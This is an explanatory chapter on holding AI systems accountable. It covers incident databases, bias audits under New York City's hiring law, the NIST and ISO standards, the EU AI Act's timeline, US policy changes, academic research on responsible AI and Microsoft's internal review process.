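Researchers can also look for harm after a system is in use. The AI Incident Database, an open collection launched in 2020, contains cases in which AI caused or nearly caused harm. Its editors review each submission. According to Stanford HAI, the database recorded fewer than 100 incidents a year until 2022, then 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025.

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses software to collect incidents from news reports in many languages. It found 435 in January 2026 and averaged 326 a month over six months. The AI Incident Database averaged about 30 a month in 2025. Such a large difference must come mostly from how the two projects search and what they count. Human editors produce more reliable records, but they add cases slowly and favour prominent stories in English-language media. The automated monitor finds more incidents,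 but it still depends on what journalists report.

Neither count can include harm that nobody notices. The health-care software that underestimated how ill Black patients were affected people at many hospitals, but a patient who missed out on extra nursing had no way of knowing why. By contrast, when Grok praised Adolf Hitler in July 2025, screenshots spread within hours. An offensive chatbot is therefore much more likely to appear in the records than an unfair ranking, regardless of which does more harm.

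A count of incidents is also a poor guide to the number of victims. Stanford HAI's examples include a wave of scams in which criminals used fake videos of the Chinese actor Jin Dong to get money from his fans. This could count as one incident or hundreds, depending on whether incidents are counted by method or by victim.

Incident databases cannot show whether AI is becoming more or less dangerous to the average user, because calculating a rate of harm also requires knowing how much people use AI. Incidents in the AI Incident Database rose by 55% between 2024 and 2025. If use doubled over the same period and reporting stayed the same, harm per use would have fallen by about a fifth. If journalists reported a larger share of AI failures in 2025, the fall would have been larger. The databases are still useful for finding out how systems fail, and a developer planning a chatbot could learn from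 reading about Grok.

### Who carries out an audit

An audit checks a system against stated criteria, without waiting for the system to fail. In an internal audit, the company's own staff do the checking. In a contracted audit, the company or its customer pays an outside firm. Independent auditors, such as journalists and academics, choose their own targets and do not need the company's permission. Examples of independent audits include ProPublica's work on COMPAS and the tests of facial analysis software that exposed large differences between groups.

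Auditors with more access to a system usually have less freedom to criticise it. Internal auditors can read the code, question the engineers and find a fault before it harms anyone, but their managers can ignore them and keep the findings secret. ProPublica could publish whatever it found, but it had to work from court records and scores without seeing how COMPAS calculated the scores. A contracted auditor sees only what the client is willing to show, and may worry that it will lose the next contract if its report is harsh.

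*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) describes an internal audit that runs alongside development and finishes before launch. Its five stages would work roughly as follows for the hiring software.

1. Scoping: the auditors establish what the software is for, compare that purpose with the company's principles, and consider whom it could harm. At this stage they can object to automatic rejection before anyone has built it.
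2. Mapping: they work out who is involved, from engineers to applicants, and interview the staff to learn how the team makes decisions. They might discover that nobody is responsible for the quality of the recruiters' old records.
3. Artifact collection: they gather the documents that the team should have produced, including datasheets and model cards. A missing document is itself a finding.
4. Testing: they try to make the software fail, for example by submitting similar CVs from different groups, and judge how likely and how serious each failure is.
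5. Reflection: they compare the results with the principles from the first stage, agree with the team on what to fix, and write a report that helps managers decide whether to launch.

The internal audit addresses a weakness in the usual fairness test by starting with the system's purpose. The imaginary software that selected old people to be turned into slurry would fail at the scoping stage, even if its error rates were equal across groups. The audit also leaves a written record, so a company cannot easily claim later that nobody knew about a fault. But the record stays inside the company, and the auditors cannot stop a launch unless managers give them that power. Accountability therefore depends on whether an outside body, such as a court or regulator, can demand the record.

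### The test in New York

New York City was the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. Under *Local Law 144 of 2021*, an employer may use an automated tool to screen candidates only if an independent auditor has audited it for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website. It must also tell candidates who live in the city about the tool, and which qualifications and characteristics it will assess, at least ten business days before using it.

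The auditor must not have helped build, sell or use the tool, or have a financial interest in the employer or supplier. An employer or supplier can still pay for the audit, so the audit is contracted, in the terms used above. The notice must let candidates request another selection process, but *Null Compliance* explains that employers don't have to provide one unless another law requires it, for example because of a disability.

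The main calculation is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. The city's rules give a worked example with 2,571 applicants, part of which appears below. Among the groups that combine sex and race in the example, White men have the highest selection rate.

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
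| White men | 412 | 215 | 52.2% | 1.000 |
| White women | 385 | 197 | 51.2% | 0.981 |
| Black men | 226 | 95 | 42.0% | 0.806 |
| Native American women | 17 | 7 | 41.2% | 0.789 |

Checking combinations of sex and race is a strength of the law, since the overall ratio for women in this example, 0.979, masks the lower ratios for some combinations. But small groups are difficult to assess. Selecting one more of the 17 Native American women would have raised their ratio from 0.789 to about 0.90. An auditor may also leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, including this one.

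For tools that give scores, the auditor must calculate the share of each group that scores above the median. This can miss a disparity in who the employer selects. Suppose 800 men and 200 women apply, and half of each group scores above the median. The impact ratio is then 1.00. If the employer interviews only the 100 highest scorers, and 95 of them are men, it selects 11.9% of the men and 2.5% of the women, a ratio of 0.21. The auditor may also report this second ratio, but the rules do not require it.

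The audit also leaves out error rates, so it might not reveal that software rejects good candidates from one group five times as often as those from another. It covers sex, race and ethnicity but not age, so it would not have tested for the age discrimination at iTutorGroup.

*Null Compliance* reports how employers responded in the first months. Its 155 student investigators acted as job seekers and looked for the required documents from 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5%) and notices from 13 (about 3%).

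This does not mean that 95% of employers broke the law, since some may not use such tools and others may have sent notices by email. The larger problem is that the city's rules cover a tool only if employers rely on it entirely, give it more weight than any other factor, or use it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could use identical software, but only the one that admits to giving it more weight than any other factor would need an audit. Outsiders cannot tell whether an employer without an audit is breaking the law or is exempt from it, which the study calls null compliance.

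Nearly all the published audits showed impact ratios above the 80% mark used in American employment law. This is weak evidence that hiring software is fair, because employers with bad results have good reason to hide them. New York City can fine an employer up to $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, and each day counts as a separate violation. *Null Compliance* puts the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year and notes that a discrimination lawsuit could cost much more. A company might prefer breaking the disclosure law to publishing evidence that rejected applicants could use against it.

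The city has also enforced the law poorly. *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), by DLA Piper, a law firm that advises employers, describes a review by the New York state comptroller, who examines how public bodies perform. The comptroller judged enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 ineffective. The city's consumer protection department relied on complaints, but when the comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools, 75% never reached the department. The department had found one problem when it reviewed the published audits of 32 companies, while the comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems.

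The department accepted most of the comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools. These changes could catch more faulty audits, but employers still decide whether the law covers them, which is its main weakness. The New York experience is poor evidence against auditing itself, since so few audits appeared. It does show that lawmakers who want disclosure need to specify who is covered, and that they cannot rely on complaints from applicants who may not know that software rejected them.

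### Voluntary standards

Companies that want a more complete procedure often use the *AI Risk Management Framework* that NIST, the American standards agency, published in January 2023. It is voluntary and groups the work into four functions, which the hiring example can illustrate:

- Govern: managers decide who is responsible for the software, what risks they will accept and how staff can raise concerns. This function supports the other three.
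- Map: the team describes the purpose and setting of the software and identifies who could suffer from its mistakes.
- Measure: the team tests for those risks, for example by comparing how often the software rejects good candidates from each group, and keeps testing after launch.
- Manage: the team decides which risks to deal with first, then fixes them, accepts them or stops using the software.

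The NIST framework lists what a company should consider but sets no maximum error rate. Two employers could follow it equally carefully and reach opposite decisions about the same software. This flexibility is useful because the framework is meant to cover hospitals as well as film recommendations, but a company's statement that it follows the framework reveals little about its products.

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from December 2023, lets outsiders check at least part of a company's accountability for AI. To be certified, a company must set up a management system for AI, with policies, assigned responsibilities, assessments of risks and effects on people, internal audits and a way of correcting mistakes. An outside certification body then examines whether the company has this system and uses it. The certificate covers the organisation's management, not a particular model. It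 is much like a certificate for a factory's quality control, which makes defects less likely but does not guarantee that any one product is sound.

### What the European Union requires

The EU's AI Act turns some of these practices into legal duties. It bans a few uses, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour, and places strict duties on high-risk systems. The European Commission's examples of high-risk uses include sorting CVs, scoring exams, assessing creditworthiness and judging the reliability of evidence. The Act leaves most AI, such as spam filters, almost unregulated.

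Eduverse's *Requirements for high-risk AI systems* reproduces the amended text, which sets seven groups of requirements:

- Risk management: the provider, meaning the company that supplies the system, must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and rights, reduce them and keep reviewing them.
- Data: it must examine where the data came from, what the data is supposed to measure and whether it contains biases.
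- Documentation: it must prepare technical documents that let authorities judge whether the system complies.
- Records: the system must keep logs automatically.
- Information: customers must receive clear instructions covering the system's accuracy, limitations and known risks.
- Human oversight: people must be able to understand the system, override its output and stop it.
- Accuracy and security: the system must perform consistently and resist errors and attacks.

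Much of this resembles a datasheet, a model card and Raji and colleagues' internal audit, and regulators can demand the results. For example, a supplier of hiring software would have to consider whether recruiters' past choices are a good measure of ability. The Act also divides responsibility between the supplier and the employer, which will make it harder for either to put all the blame on the other. The supplier must design and document the software properly and monitor it after sale. The employer must oversee its use, and both must report serious incidents.

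The law leaves room for judgement in awkward places. The supplier must report how well the software works for specific groups only "when appropriate", and remaining risks must be "acceptable", but the law does not define an acceptable level. A human overseer must be able to reverse a decision and must know about the tendency to trust computers too much, but nobody is required to look at all 900 rejected applications. The technical documentation goes to authorities rather than the public, so the law may produce accountability without much transparency for applicants.

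None of these duties for hiring software applies yet. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the following dates.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Most bans, including social scoring and recognising emotions at work |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Duties to disclose, for example, that a user is talking to a chatbot; enforcement of the rules already in force |
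| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI that makes sexual deepfakes without consent or child sexual abuse material; older systems must mark synthetic content |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses such as hiring, education and border control |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI built into products such as lifts and toys |

The rules for hiring software were due to apply from 2 August 2026. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) explains that the EU postponed them through an amending law that took effect on 27 July. The European Commission justified the delay by citing missing technical standards, which two European standards bodies were supposed to finish by August 2025. Without these standards, companies would have had to make systems accurate and robust without knowing exactly what inspectors would check.

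That is a fair reason for some delay, but applicants will wait 16 months longer for protection because of work that companies' own experts often help to do. The law firm White & Case notes that the extension does not materially reduce what companies must eventually do. New York's experience suggests that regulators should also use the time to prepare, because detailed duties achieve little if inspectors cannot recognise a bad audit.

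### The American reversal

In October 2023, US President Joe Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the most powerful AI models to share safety test results with the government and directed federal agencies to address discrimination by AI. President Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he signed an order, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence", that directed agencies to review what they had done under Biden's order and undo anything that stood in the way of American dominance in AI.

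In its July 2025 *America's AI Action Plan*, the Trump administration told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its risk framework. Companies can still measure whether their software discriminates, and the framework's four functions do not depend on those words. But the plan shows a risk of relying on a government's voluntary standard, which the next government can rewrite. In December 2025, Trump also ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge in court state AI laws, the main alternative to federal rules.

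At a summit in Paris in February 2025, about 60 countries and international bodies, including China, signed a statement in favour of inclusive and sustainable AI. The United States and Britain refused. The American vice-president, JD Vance, warned the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry. The British government said the statement was not clear enough about global governance and did not deal sufficiently with national security. The statement was not binding, but the refusals ended the impression that the leading AI countries agreed even on soft law, principles that no court enforces directly.

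### How much existing law already enforces

Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, points out in the collection by Akinwumi and colleagues that older laws still apply to AI after AI policy is repealed. Employers who use AI to hire must follow the same civil rights laws as those who do not, so she advises them to involve lawyers before buying a tool, test it on their own data and monitor its effects. She expects suppliers to reveal little about how their products work, which makes the employer's own tests more important.

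In a paper presented in Legal Theory Blog's *Ali on the Right to a Fair Algorithm* (2026), Duha Ali of California State Polytechnic University examines how many of the principles set out by UNESCO, the OECD and others are already enforceable in American courts. Ali pairs the principle of fairness with disparate impact law, under which a practice that disadvantages a protected group can be illegal even if nobody intended to discriminate. For the right to an explanation, she uses credit and housing laws that let individuals sue.

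If Ali is right, a company that endorses fairness cannot simply drop that commitment when it becomes inconvenient. The argument is strongest for hiring, housing and credit, because discrimination laws already cover them. It applies less to people misled by chatbots or tracked by cameras. Even in hiring, the law depends on enforcement, and in April 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate impact cases a low priority. Rejected applicants can still sue, but they need money, lawyers and some evidence that software treated them unfairly.

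Ali regards transparency and human oversight as promises that the courts have not yet fulfilled. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let a judge consider a COMPAS score in sentencing a man who could not find out how the tool had calculated it. In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley is suing Workday, which supplies hiring software, after employers that used the software rejected him for more than 100 jobs. The court has allowed him to argue that Workday shares responsibility with the employers, but a 2026 ruling narrowed his access to Workday's own bias tests.

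Ali proposes several ways around such obstacles, including contracts between employers and suppliers, industry certification, and company directors' duty to oversee serious risks. Contracts look the most practical, because an employer can refuse to buy software until the supplier agrees to share its bias tests. But the employer may keep the results to itself, especially if they would help applicants like Mobley sue.

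## Universities and the academic research community

Academics supply many of the concepts, tests and findings that the rest of the field uses. They proved that common definitions of fairness conflict, and a team led from Berkeley worked out why health-care software underestimated how ill Black patients were. Universities also train people who do this work elsewhere. The 155 investigators who searched for hiring audits in New York were students, and the research that led to the Algorithmic Justice League began with a student project at MIT.

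Academics can spend years on questions that no customer has asked and publish findings that embarrass a supplier. However, they usually need permission to study a system in use, and they cannot make anyone fix it. The health-care study depended on a hospital sharing its records and a manufacturer being willing to repeat the analysis. Some academics also take money from the companies they study.

### From a workshop to two conferences

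Computer scientists publish much of their best work at conferences, where reviewers judge full papers, rather than in journals. Before 2014, a paper on discrimination by software had to compete for space with papers on faster or more accurate algorithms. That December, Solon Barocas and Moritz Hardt organised a workshop on fairness, accountability and transparency at NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference. Researchers repeated the workshop in later years, and in February 2018 the subject got its own conference, now called FAccT and run by the ACM. The first conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES) took place the same month.

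By July 2025, FAccT had published 937 papers and AIES 833. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) sorted all of them by the risks they address. Discrimination, exclusion and toxic language formed by far the largest group. The most common topic in that group was bias in automated decisions, the subject of the original workshop. Deliberate misuse of AI got little attention until about 2024. One person sorted the papers from their titles and abstracts, so small differences between categories mean little, but earlier surveys of the same conferences found the same emphasis.

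Specialist conferences on AI ethics help researchers find each other and give students somewhere to publish, but they also let other researchers avoid the subject. The AI Index (2021) reported that the number of papers with ethics terms in their titles at leading AI and robotics conferences more than doubled between 2015 and 2020, though they remained rare.

### How the disciplines differ

Suppose hiring software rejects good candidates from one group more often than those from another. A computer scientist would write down a definition of fairness, then prove what follows from it or design an algorithm that satisfies it. Anyone can check the proof, and it applies to every tool that fits the definition. But a proof cannot show whether the definition captures what people mean by fairness.

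A philosopher would ask what the employer owes the applicants, and test each proposed principle by looking for cases where it gives an unacceptable answer. Philosophers also examine the research field itself. *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019) argues that types of model, such as deep learning, shape what researchers work on, and that social and political values influence which type prevails. For example, deep learning needs a lot of data and computing power, so a field that adopts it favours organisations that can afford both, even if no researcher intended this.

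A social scientist would watch or interview the recruiters, and might find that they ignore the software's scores. Such research has grown quickly. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026) reviews 161 studies of how people in companies handle responsible AI, including two from 2019 and 49 from 2024. But fieldwork is slow, and the studies probably describe the more willing firms, because a company with something to hide is unlikely to let an interviewer in.

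Researchers may use the same word for different projects. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that papers on ethics and safety share a concern about AI systems that nobody can explain. In the ethics papers, researchers mostly want reasons that a person can understand and act on, while in the safety papers they want to see inside the model so that people can monitor and control it. A diagram of a model's internal workings could be a real advance for safety research without showing a rejected applicant what to change.

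### Five university centres

Universities have set up centres to bring these disciplines together. They differ a good deal in what they produce.

| Centre | University | Main products |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford HAI | Stanford | The yearly AI Index, research grants, courses for officials and executives |
| Institute for Ethics in AI | Oxford | Philosophical research and public lectures |
| Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence | Cambridge | Research on AI's social effects, and a master's degree in AI ethics |
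| Center for Information Technology Policy | Princeton | Measurements of how digital systems behave, and policy advice |
| BRAID | Edinburgh | Funding and events for arts and humanities research on AI |

Stanford HAI's most widely used product is probably the AI Index, which has tracked the field since 2017. A committee of academics and people from industry leads the work, according to Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026). The index collects figures that would otherwise be scattered among companies, conferences and governments. Compiling it also involves deciding what to count, and those choices matter a great deal for research papers.

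Princeton's centre has done some of its most useful work on the reliability of research. In 2023 Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan surveyed reports of leakage, an error in which information about the test answers gets into a model's training and makes the model seem more accurate than it is. They found it affected 294 papers in 17 fields, including medicine and political science. A hospital that bought a tool based on such a paper could harm patients even without any bias or bad intent.

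The Oxford and Cambridge centres are harder to assess, because a lecture or a philosophical argument may influence people years later without any record of it. The Cambridge master's degree has a more definite result, since its graduates can take the methods into companies and government. BRAID runs funding calls and events with the Ada Lovelace Institute and the BBC, and much of the work it funds therefore happens outside Edinburgh.

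### How much research there is

Stanford HAI counts papers on responsible AI at FAccT, AIES and four general conferences (AAAI, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR). The total rose from 329 in 2019 to 1,278 in 2024, then by 19% to 1,521 in 2025. The number of papers also rose in 2025 in each of the four subtopics that Stanford HAI tracks.

| Subtopic | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security and safety | 521 | 641 | 23% |
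| Fairness and bias | 408 | 462 | 13% |
| Transparency and explainability | 355 | 405 | 14% |
| Privacy and data governance | 186 | 248 | 33% |

The 2025 figures add up to 1,756 because a paper can belong to more than one subtopic.

Papers on responsible AI made up about 8% of all papers at each of the four general conferences in 2025. This share has been only roughly stable since 2019, although Stanford HAI describes it as flat. At AAAI it fell from about 13% to 8% in a single year, while at ICML it rose from 3.4% in 2023 to 8.2% in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025). There is no sign of a lasting rise, so the growth in the number of responsible AI papers there mostly reflects the growth of the conferences.

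Stanford HAI's method of counting responsible AI papers favours technical work. The institute searched for papers containing keywords, used a language model to assess most of the results from their titles and abstracts, and had people check those found through ambiguous words such as "bias". The keywords include "attacks", "causality" and "interpretability", so a paper on making an image classifier harder to fool can count as responsible AI. A study of how companies treat the workers who label their data might contain none of the keywords. In 2025, the method counted only 67% of the papers at FAccT and 55% of those at AIES, although both conferences are devoted to the subject.

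### Whether China has overtaken the United States

Stanford HAI reports that China produced 812 of these papers in 2025 and the United States 394, whereas the United States had produced more in 2024. The two latest editions of the index give different figures for 2024.

| Year of papers | Edition of the index | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2025 | 669 | 268 |
| 2024 | 2026 | 788 | 322 |
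| 2025 | 2026 | 394 | 812 |

Stanford HAI raised both countries' figures for 2024 by about a fifth without explaining why, even though the total stayed at 1,278. It also doesn't say how it assigns papers to countries. A paper with authors in two countries presumably counts for both, because the ten leading countries' figures for 2025 add up to 1,811, more than the number of papers.

According to the 2026 edition, the United States contributed to 62% of the papers in 2024 and 26% in 2025. Research groups seldom shrink that fast, since a paper published in 2025 usually depends on grants and students from earlier years. The two figures also have the same digits in reverse order. That may be a coincidence, but an error or a change in how Stanford HAI counted papers seems at least as likely as a real drop.

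The Chinese increase is easier to believe. China also leads in AI publications overall, and *Responsible AI* (2024), a study of publication records, had already found Chinese universities pulling ahead rapidly among the most productive institutions. The study suggests that they may have been responding to principles for responsible AI that the Chinese government issued in June 2019. If American output had stayed at 788 in 2025, China would still have been slightly ahead.

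China's lead in this count does not extend to every part of the subject. In *Whose fairness?*, Shrestha, Gautam and colleagues (2026) examined 692 papers on bias in AI. First authors in China wrote 17.2% of the papers on language models but only 1.3% of those on general methods for defining and reducing unfairness, while first authors in the United States wrote 58.3% of the latter. Shrestha and colleagues deliberately searched FAccT's proceedings, which probably raised the American share, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap. China's strength seems to lie in technical work, which is easy to find with Stanford HAI's keywords.

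### What researchers value and whom they study

Most machine learning researchers don't specialise in ethics, but they influence AI more than those who do. Abeba Birhane and colleagues therefore read 100 highly cited machine learning papers and recorded the values that the authors used to justify their work. *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022) reports that performance was the most common value in a 2021 draft of the study, appearing in 87% of the papers. According to the version published in 2022, 15% of the papers connected the work to a need in society and 1% discussed how it might do harm.

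*Automating Ambiguity* (2022), Birhane's doctoral thesis, concludes that even values that look technical, such as accuracy, are not politically neutral. The health-care software, for example, predicted costs accurately and still disadvantaged Black patients. Machine learning researchers could reply that they cannot foresee all the thousands of uses of a general method. This excuses them from predicting every harm, but hardly explains why 99 papers out of 100 mentioned none. The newest papers in the sample date from 2019, and NeurIPS began asking authors to discuss broader effects in 2020, so more recent papers may include more about harm. It is harder to find out whether researchers chose different projects as a result.

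Fairness specialists have blind spots too. *WEIRD FAccTs* (Septiandri, Constantinides and colleagues, 2023) examined the 416 papers that FAccT published from 2018 to 2022. The title uses a psychology acronym for people who are Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic. The researchers could identify the countries of the people studied, either as participants or as records in a dataset, in 128 of the papers.

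| People studied | FAccT papers | Papers at CHI, a conference on human-computer interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Only from Western countries | 84% | 76% |
| Only from non-Western countries | 7% | 18% |
| Both | 9% | 6% |

Western countries have less than 12% of the world's population. In 63% of the FAccT papers, everyone studied was in the United States. Septiandri and colleagues also report that Americans made up 93.6% of all the people studied, but this figure is less useful because they counted the people in a dataset again each time a paper used it. For example, the 1,000 people in a set of German credit records count as 13,000.

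Convenience explains much of the imbalance. Seventy per cent of the 128 papers used only ready-made datasets, and the two most popular were American. Census records of people's incomes appeared in 23 papers and the COMPAS data in 21. Reusing a dataset makes sense for comparing algorithms, but it also spreads the dataset's faults, and the COMPAS data turned out to contain an important error. Septiandri and colleagues recommend that researchers collect their own data from neglected populations. This is sensible advice, but their own results barely support it, because the papers whose authors had collected data were only slightly less Western and the difference was not statistically significant.

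Where researchers come from can affect which biases they test for, because a fairness metric can compare error rates between any two groups, but somebody has to choose the groups. A test designed around American categories of race will not detect discrimination by caste in India or Nepal. Shrestha and colleagues, most of whom work in Nepal, say their earlier research found that language models show bias there in ways that tests developed elsewhere may miss.

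The newer studies suggest that the imbalance persists. Authors in the United States led 48.7% of the 692 papers on bias, and researchers in Africa, Latin America and South Asia rarely appeared even as co-authors. Research on companies is similarly narrow, although the field aims to advise a worldwide industry. Of the 161 studies of industry practice, 130 included participants from the United States and only nine included any from Asia.

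Some obstacles are practical. *Documenting Patterns of Exoticism of Marginalized Populations within Text-to-Image Generators* (2025) calls for FAccT and AIES to stop requiring authors to attend in person, because researchers from poorer countries face expensive travel and complicated visa applications. Dropping the requirement would cost little and would help people who have already written a paper, but it would do less for those without the time, data or computing power to write one.

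### Ethics teaching in computer science

Teaching may reach more future developers than research does, since most people who study computer science will never attend FAccT. Universities have traditionally offered a separate ethics course. In 2020, Casey Fiesler and colleagues analysed 115 technology ethics syllabuses and found little agreement on what to cover. A separate course also makes it easy for students to treat ethics as outside their field.

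Harvard's Embedded EthiCS programme teaches ethics within ordinary computing courses. Philosophers work with each course's lecturer to design a session on a moral problem raised by the technical material, usually followed by an assignment. Students learning to train a classifier, for example, might have to decide which errors are worse, and for whom. The approach needs philosophers who understand the material and lecturers willing to give up an hour of class, and a single session gives students little ethics teaching in a course that lasts several months.

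Diane Horton and colleagues at the University of Toronto tested similar sessions. They reported in 2022 that students who attended became more interested in the ethics of technology, and more confident about handling ethical problems, than students in a comparison group. This is encouraging, but the students were describing themselves shortly after the teaching, and greater confidence can be a bad sign if their judgement has not also improved.

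In the experiment with the ACM's code of ethics, the code made no visible difference to people's choices. That experiment came closer to measuring conduct, but it tested a document rather than a course. A better study would randomly assign students to ethics sessions and, a year or two later, give them a programming task with a hidden problem, such as data collected without consent, to see who raises it. Without such evidence, universities can reasonably say that ethics teaching changes students' attitudes, but not that it changes the software they later write.

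### Public funding

Britain has funded responsible AI as a research subject in its own right. The Arts and Humanities Research Council is giving BRAID £15.9 million from 2022 to 2028. In 2023 the government's research funding agency also put £31 million into Responsible AI UK, a consortium led by the University of Southampton. The same year, ministers gave £100 million to the taskforce that became the AI Safety Institute. Most of the new money went to the taskforce, but that doesn't show the government thought its work most important, since testing advanced models costs more than interviewing people or reading archives.

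Tollon and Vallor, who wrote their history of the field for BRAID, argue that the arts and humanities reveal social systems, values and incentives that technical research overlooks. They have an obvious interest in saying so, but the argument is fair, because a computer scientist can measure how accurately police cameras read number plates without ever asking how living under the cameras affects people.

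In the United States, public funding has become less dependable. In April 2025 the National Science Foundation, a major funder of academic computer science, began cancelling grants that it said no longer matched its priorities, giving misinformation and diversity, equity and inclusion as examples. It cancelled more than a thousand within weeks. Research on science education was affected most, and it is unclear how many of the projects concerned AI, but a study of whether hiring software disadvantages women could easily be classed as diversity, equity and inclusion research. In June a federal judge ordered the foundation and other agencies to restore grants to researchers at the University of California, but the order did not help researchers at most other universities.

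The standards agency NIST also faced deep cuts, and Tollon and Vallor wrote in June 2025 that its work on AI standards might not survive them. In July the Trump administration told NIST to revise its risk framework, so it evidently expected some of that work to continue. Universities may recover more slowly. A grant typically pays doctoral students for several years, and students who lose their funding halfway through often leave research. Companies, regulators and campaign groups then lose skilled people they would later have hired.

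## Responsible AI programmes inside companies

A responsible AI programme is the set of principles, staff, reviews and tools a company uses to check its own AI systems. Like internal auditors, the programme's staff can examine a product before anyone uses it, but they are paid by the company that wants to sell it.

A full programme has five parts. The examples in the table are for a supplier of software that ranks job applications.

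| Part | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Principles | State what the company will and won't do | No automatic rejection of applicants |
| An owner | Gives one person or office responsibility for the programme | A chief responsible AI officer |
| A review process | Settles which products need checking, when and by whom | Staff who did not build the software examine it before launch |
| Tools | Help teams to test and document their work | Code that compares error rates between groups |
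| Power to stop a release | Lets reviewers delay or block a product | No launch until the error rates are closer |

The power to stop a release is the part of a responsible AI programme that costs a company sales. Without it, reviewers who find that screening software rejects half the good candidates from a small group can only ask their colleagues to delay the release. This power is also the hardest part for outsiders to check, because companies publicise their principles but seldom say which products they cancelled.

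### Microsoft's programme

Microsoft has described its programme in unusual detail. ConductAtlas lists Microsoft's six principles as fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, and accountability. Most other companies could endorse the same principles, so what Microsoft built around them is more interesting.

In 2016 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and its research director, Eric Horvitz, founded Aether, an advisory committee of experts in technology, ethics, law and policy from across the company. According to *Aether Committee*, on Eric Horvitz's website, one of Aether's working groups proposed criteria in 2017 for deciding which projects needed special scrutiny, and began reviewing them. In 2019 the committee helped set up a permanent Office of Responsible AI, which took over the reviews. Aether went back to giving advice, for example by studying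 GPT-4 months before its general release.

According to Microsoft's training material, the company's Office of Responsible AI sets internal rules, prepares staff and customers to follow them, reviews sensitive cases, and helps to shape new laws. Combining these jobs has practical advantages, since people who review products know which rules are workable. But it also means that the same office judges Microsoft's products and argues for the laws that will govern them, and Microsoft has a financial interest in both.

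Senior executives oversee the office through a Responsible AI Council, which Smith leads with the chief technology officer, Kevin Scott. In the product groups, employees called responsible AI champions help colleagues apply the rules.

Microsoft sets out its rules in its Responsible AI Standard, whose second version dates from 2022. The standard is far more specific than the six principles. A team must write an impact assessment early in a project, get approval from reviewers before development starts, and update the assessment at least once a year. To meet the fairness goals, the team must identify groups that the system might serve badly, set a maximum difference in performance between groups, and test whether the system stays within it. Mittelstadt found working methods of this sort in hospitals but not in AI companies.

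However, each team sets its own maximum difference between groups. A team that misses its criteria for human oversight must agree with its reviewers on how to manage the gap until it is closed, which is a weaker requirement than holding the product back. If differences between groups remain after testing, the team must tell customers about them. This helps an employer buying hiring software more than it helps the applicants.

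Microsoft has since rewritten the standard, so these clauses may have changed. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026), the new version has core requirements for every system and extra ones for particular cases, such as AI agents. It also covers Microsoft's use of AI that other companies developed.

### How a sensitive use goes through review

Microsoft calls a use of AI sensitive if it could seriously affect someone's legal position or life opportunities, injure them physically or psychologically, or restrict their human rights. Hiring software qualifies because it affects who gets a job. Microsoft's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, a submission to the OECD, distinguishes sensitive uses from restricted ones, which are subject to specific limits set in advance.

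Microsoft's *Put responsible AI frameworks in action*, a training page, follows one real request through the process. A law enforcement agency wanted facial recognition to check drivers' identities at traffic stops, to speed up check-in at prisons, and to confirm who prisoners were as they moved around inside. The review had three stages:

1. Identification: an employee recognised that the uses might be sensitive and reported them through an internal tool, which sent the report to the local responsible AI champion.
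2. Assessment: the champion worked with the Office of Responsible AI, the sales team and the customer to establish the facts and the likely effects. Champions also look for earlier decisions on similar cases. This request went on to Aether's working group on sensitive uses.
3. Mitigation: the working group decided each use separately. It refused to support the traffic stops, because a wrong match could lead to a wrongful arrest. It allowed a trial system for the prisons, provided that people kept control of it, the agency trained its staff, and the agency came back to Microsoft before extending it.

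The agency dropped the traffic-stop plan. Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech* describes Microsoft telling a California police department that real-time facial recognition was premature, probably in response to the same request. The case went through the older Aether process, and senior executives made the final decision on anything new and important.

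The reviewers were right to separate the three uses, because the software was much the same in each but the danger differed. Their reason for refusing is more troubling. Calling the use in traffic stops "premature" suggests that it would become acceptable once the software made fewer mistakes. But some people object to police identifying every driver they stop, however accurate the software is, just as they object to cameras that read number plates.

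Microsoft's reviewers have handled more than 1,900 sensitive use cases since 2019, including more than 450 between July 2025 and June 2026. Over 30% of the recent cases involved AI agents or similar autonomous features, and nearly 30% were systems built for a particular customer. Microsoft also reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features in the same 12 months. It can review this many partly because employees answer a few factual questions about a product and software then determines which requirements apply. This lets Microsoft focus its effort on risky products, as long as employees describe their own products accurately. Microsoft has added quality checks on the answers.

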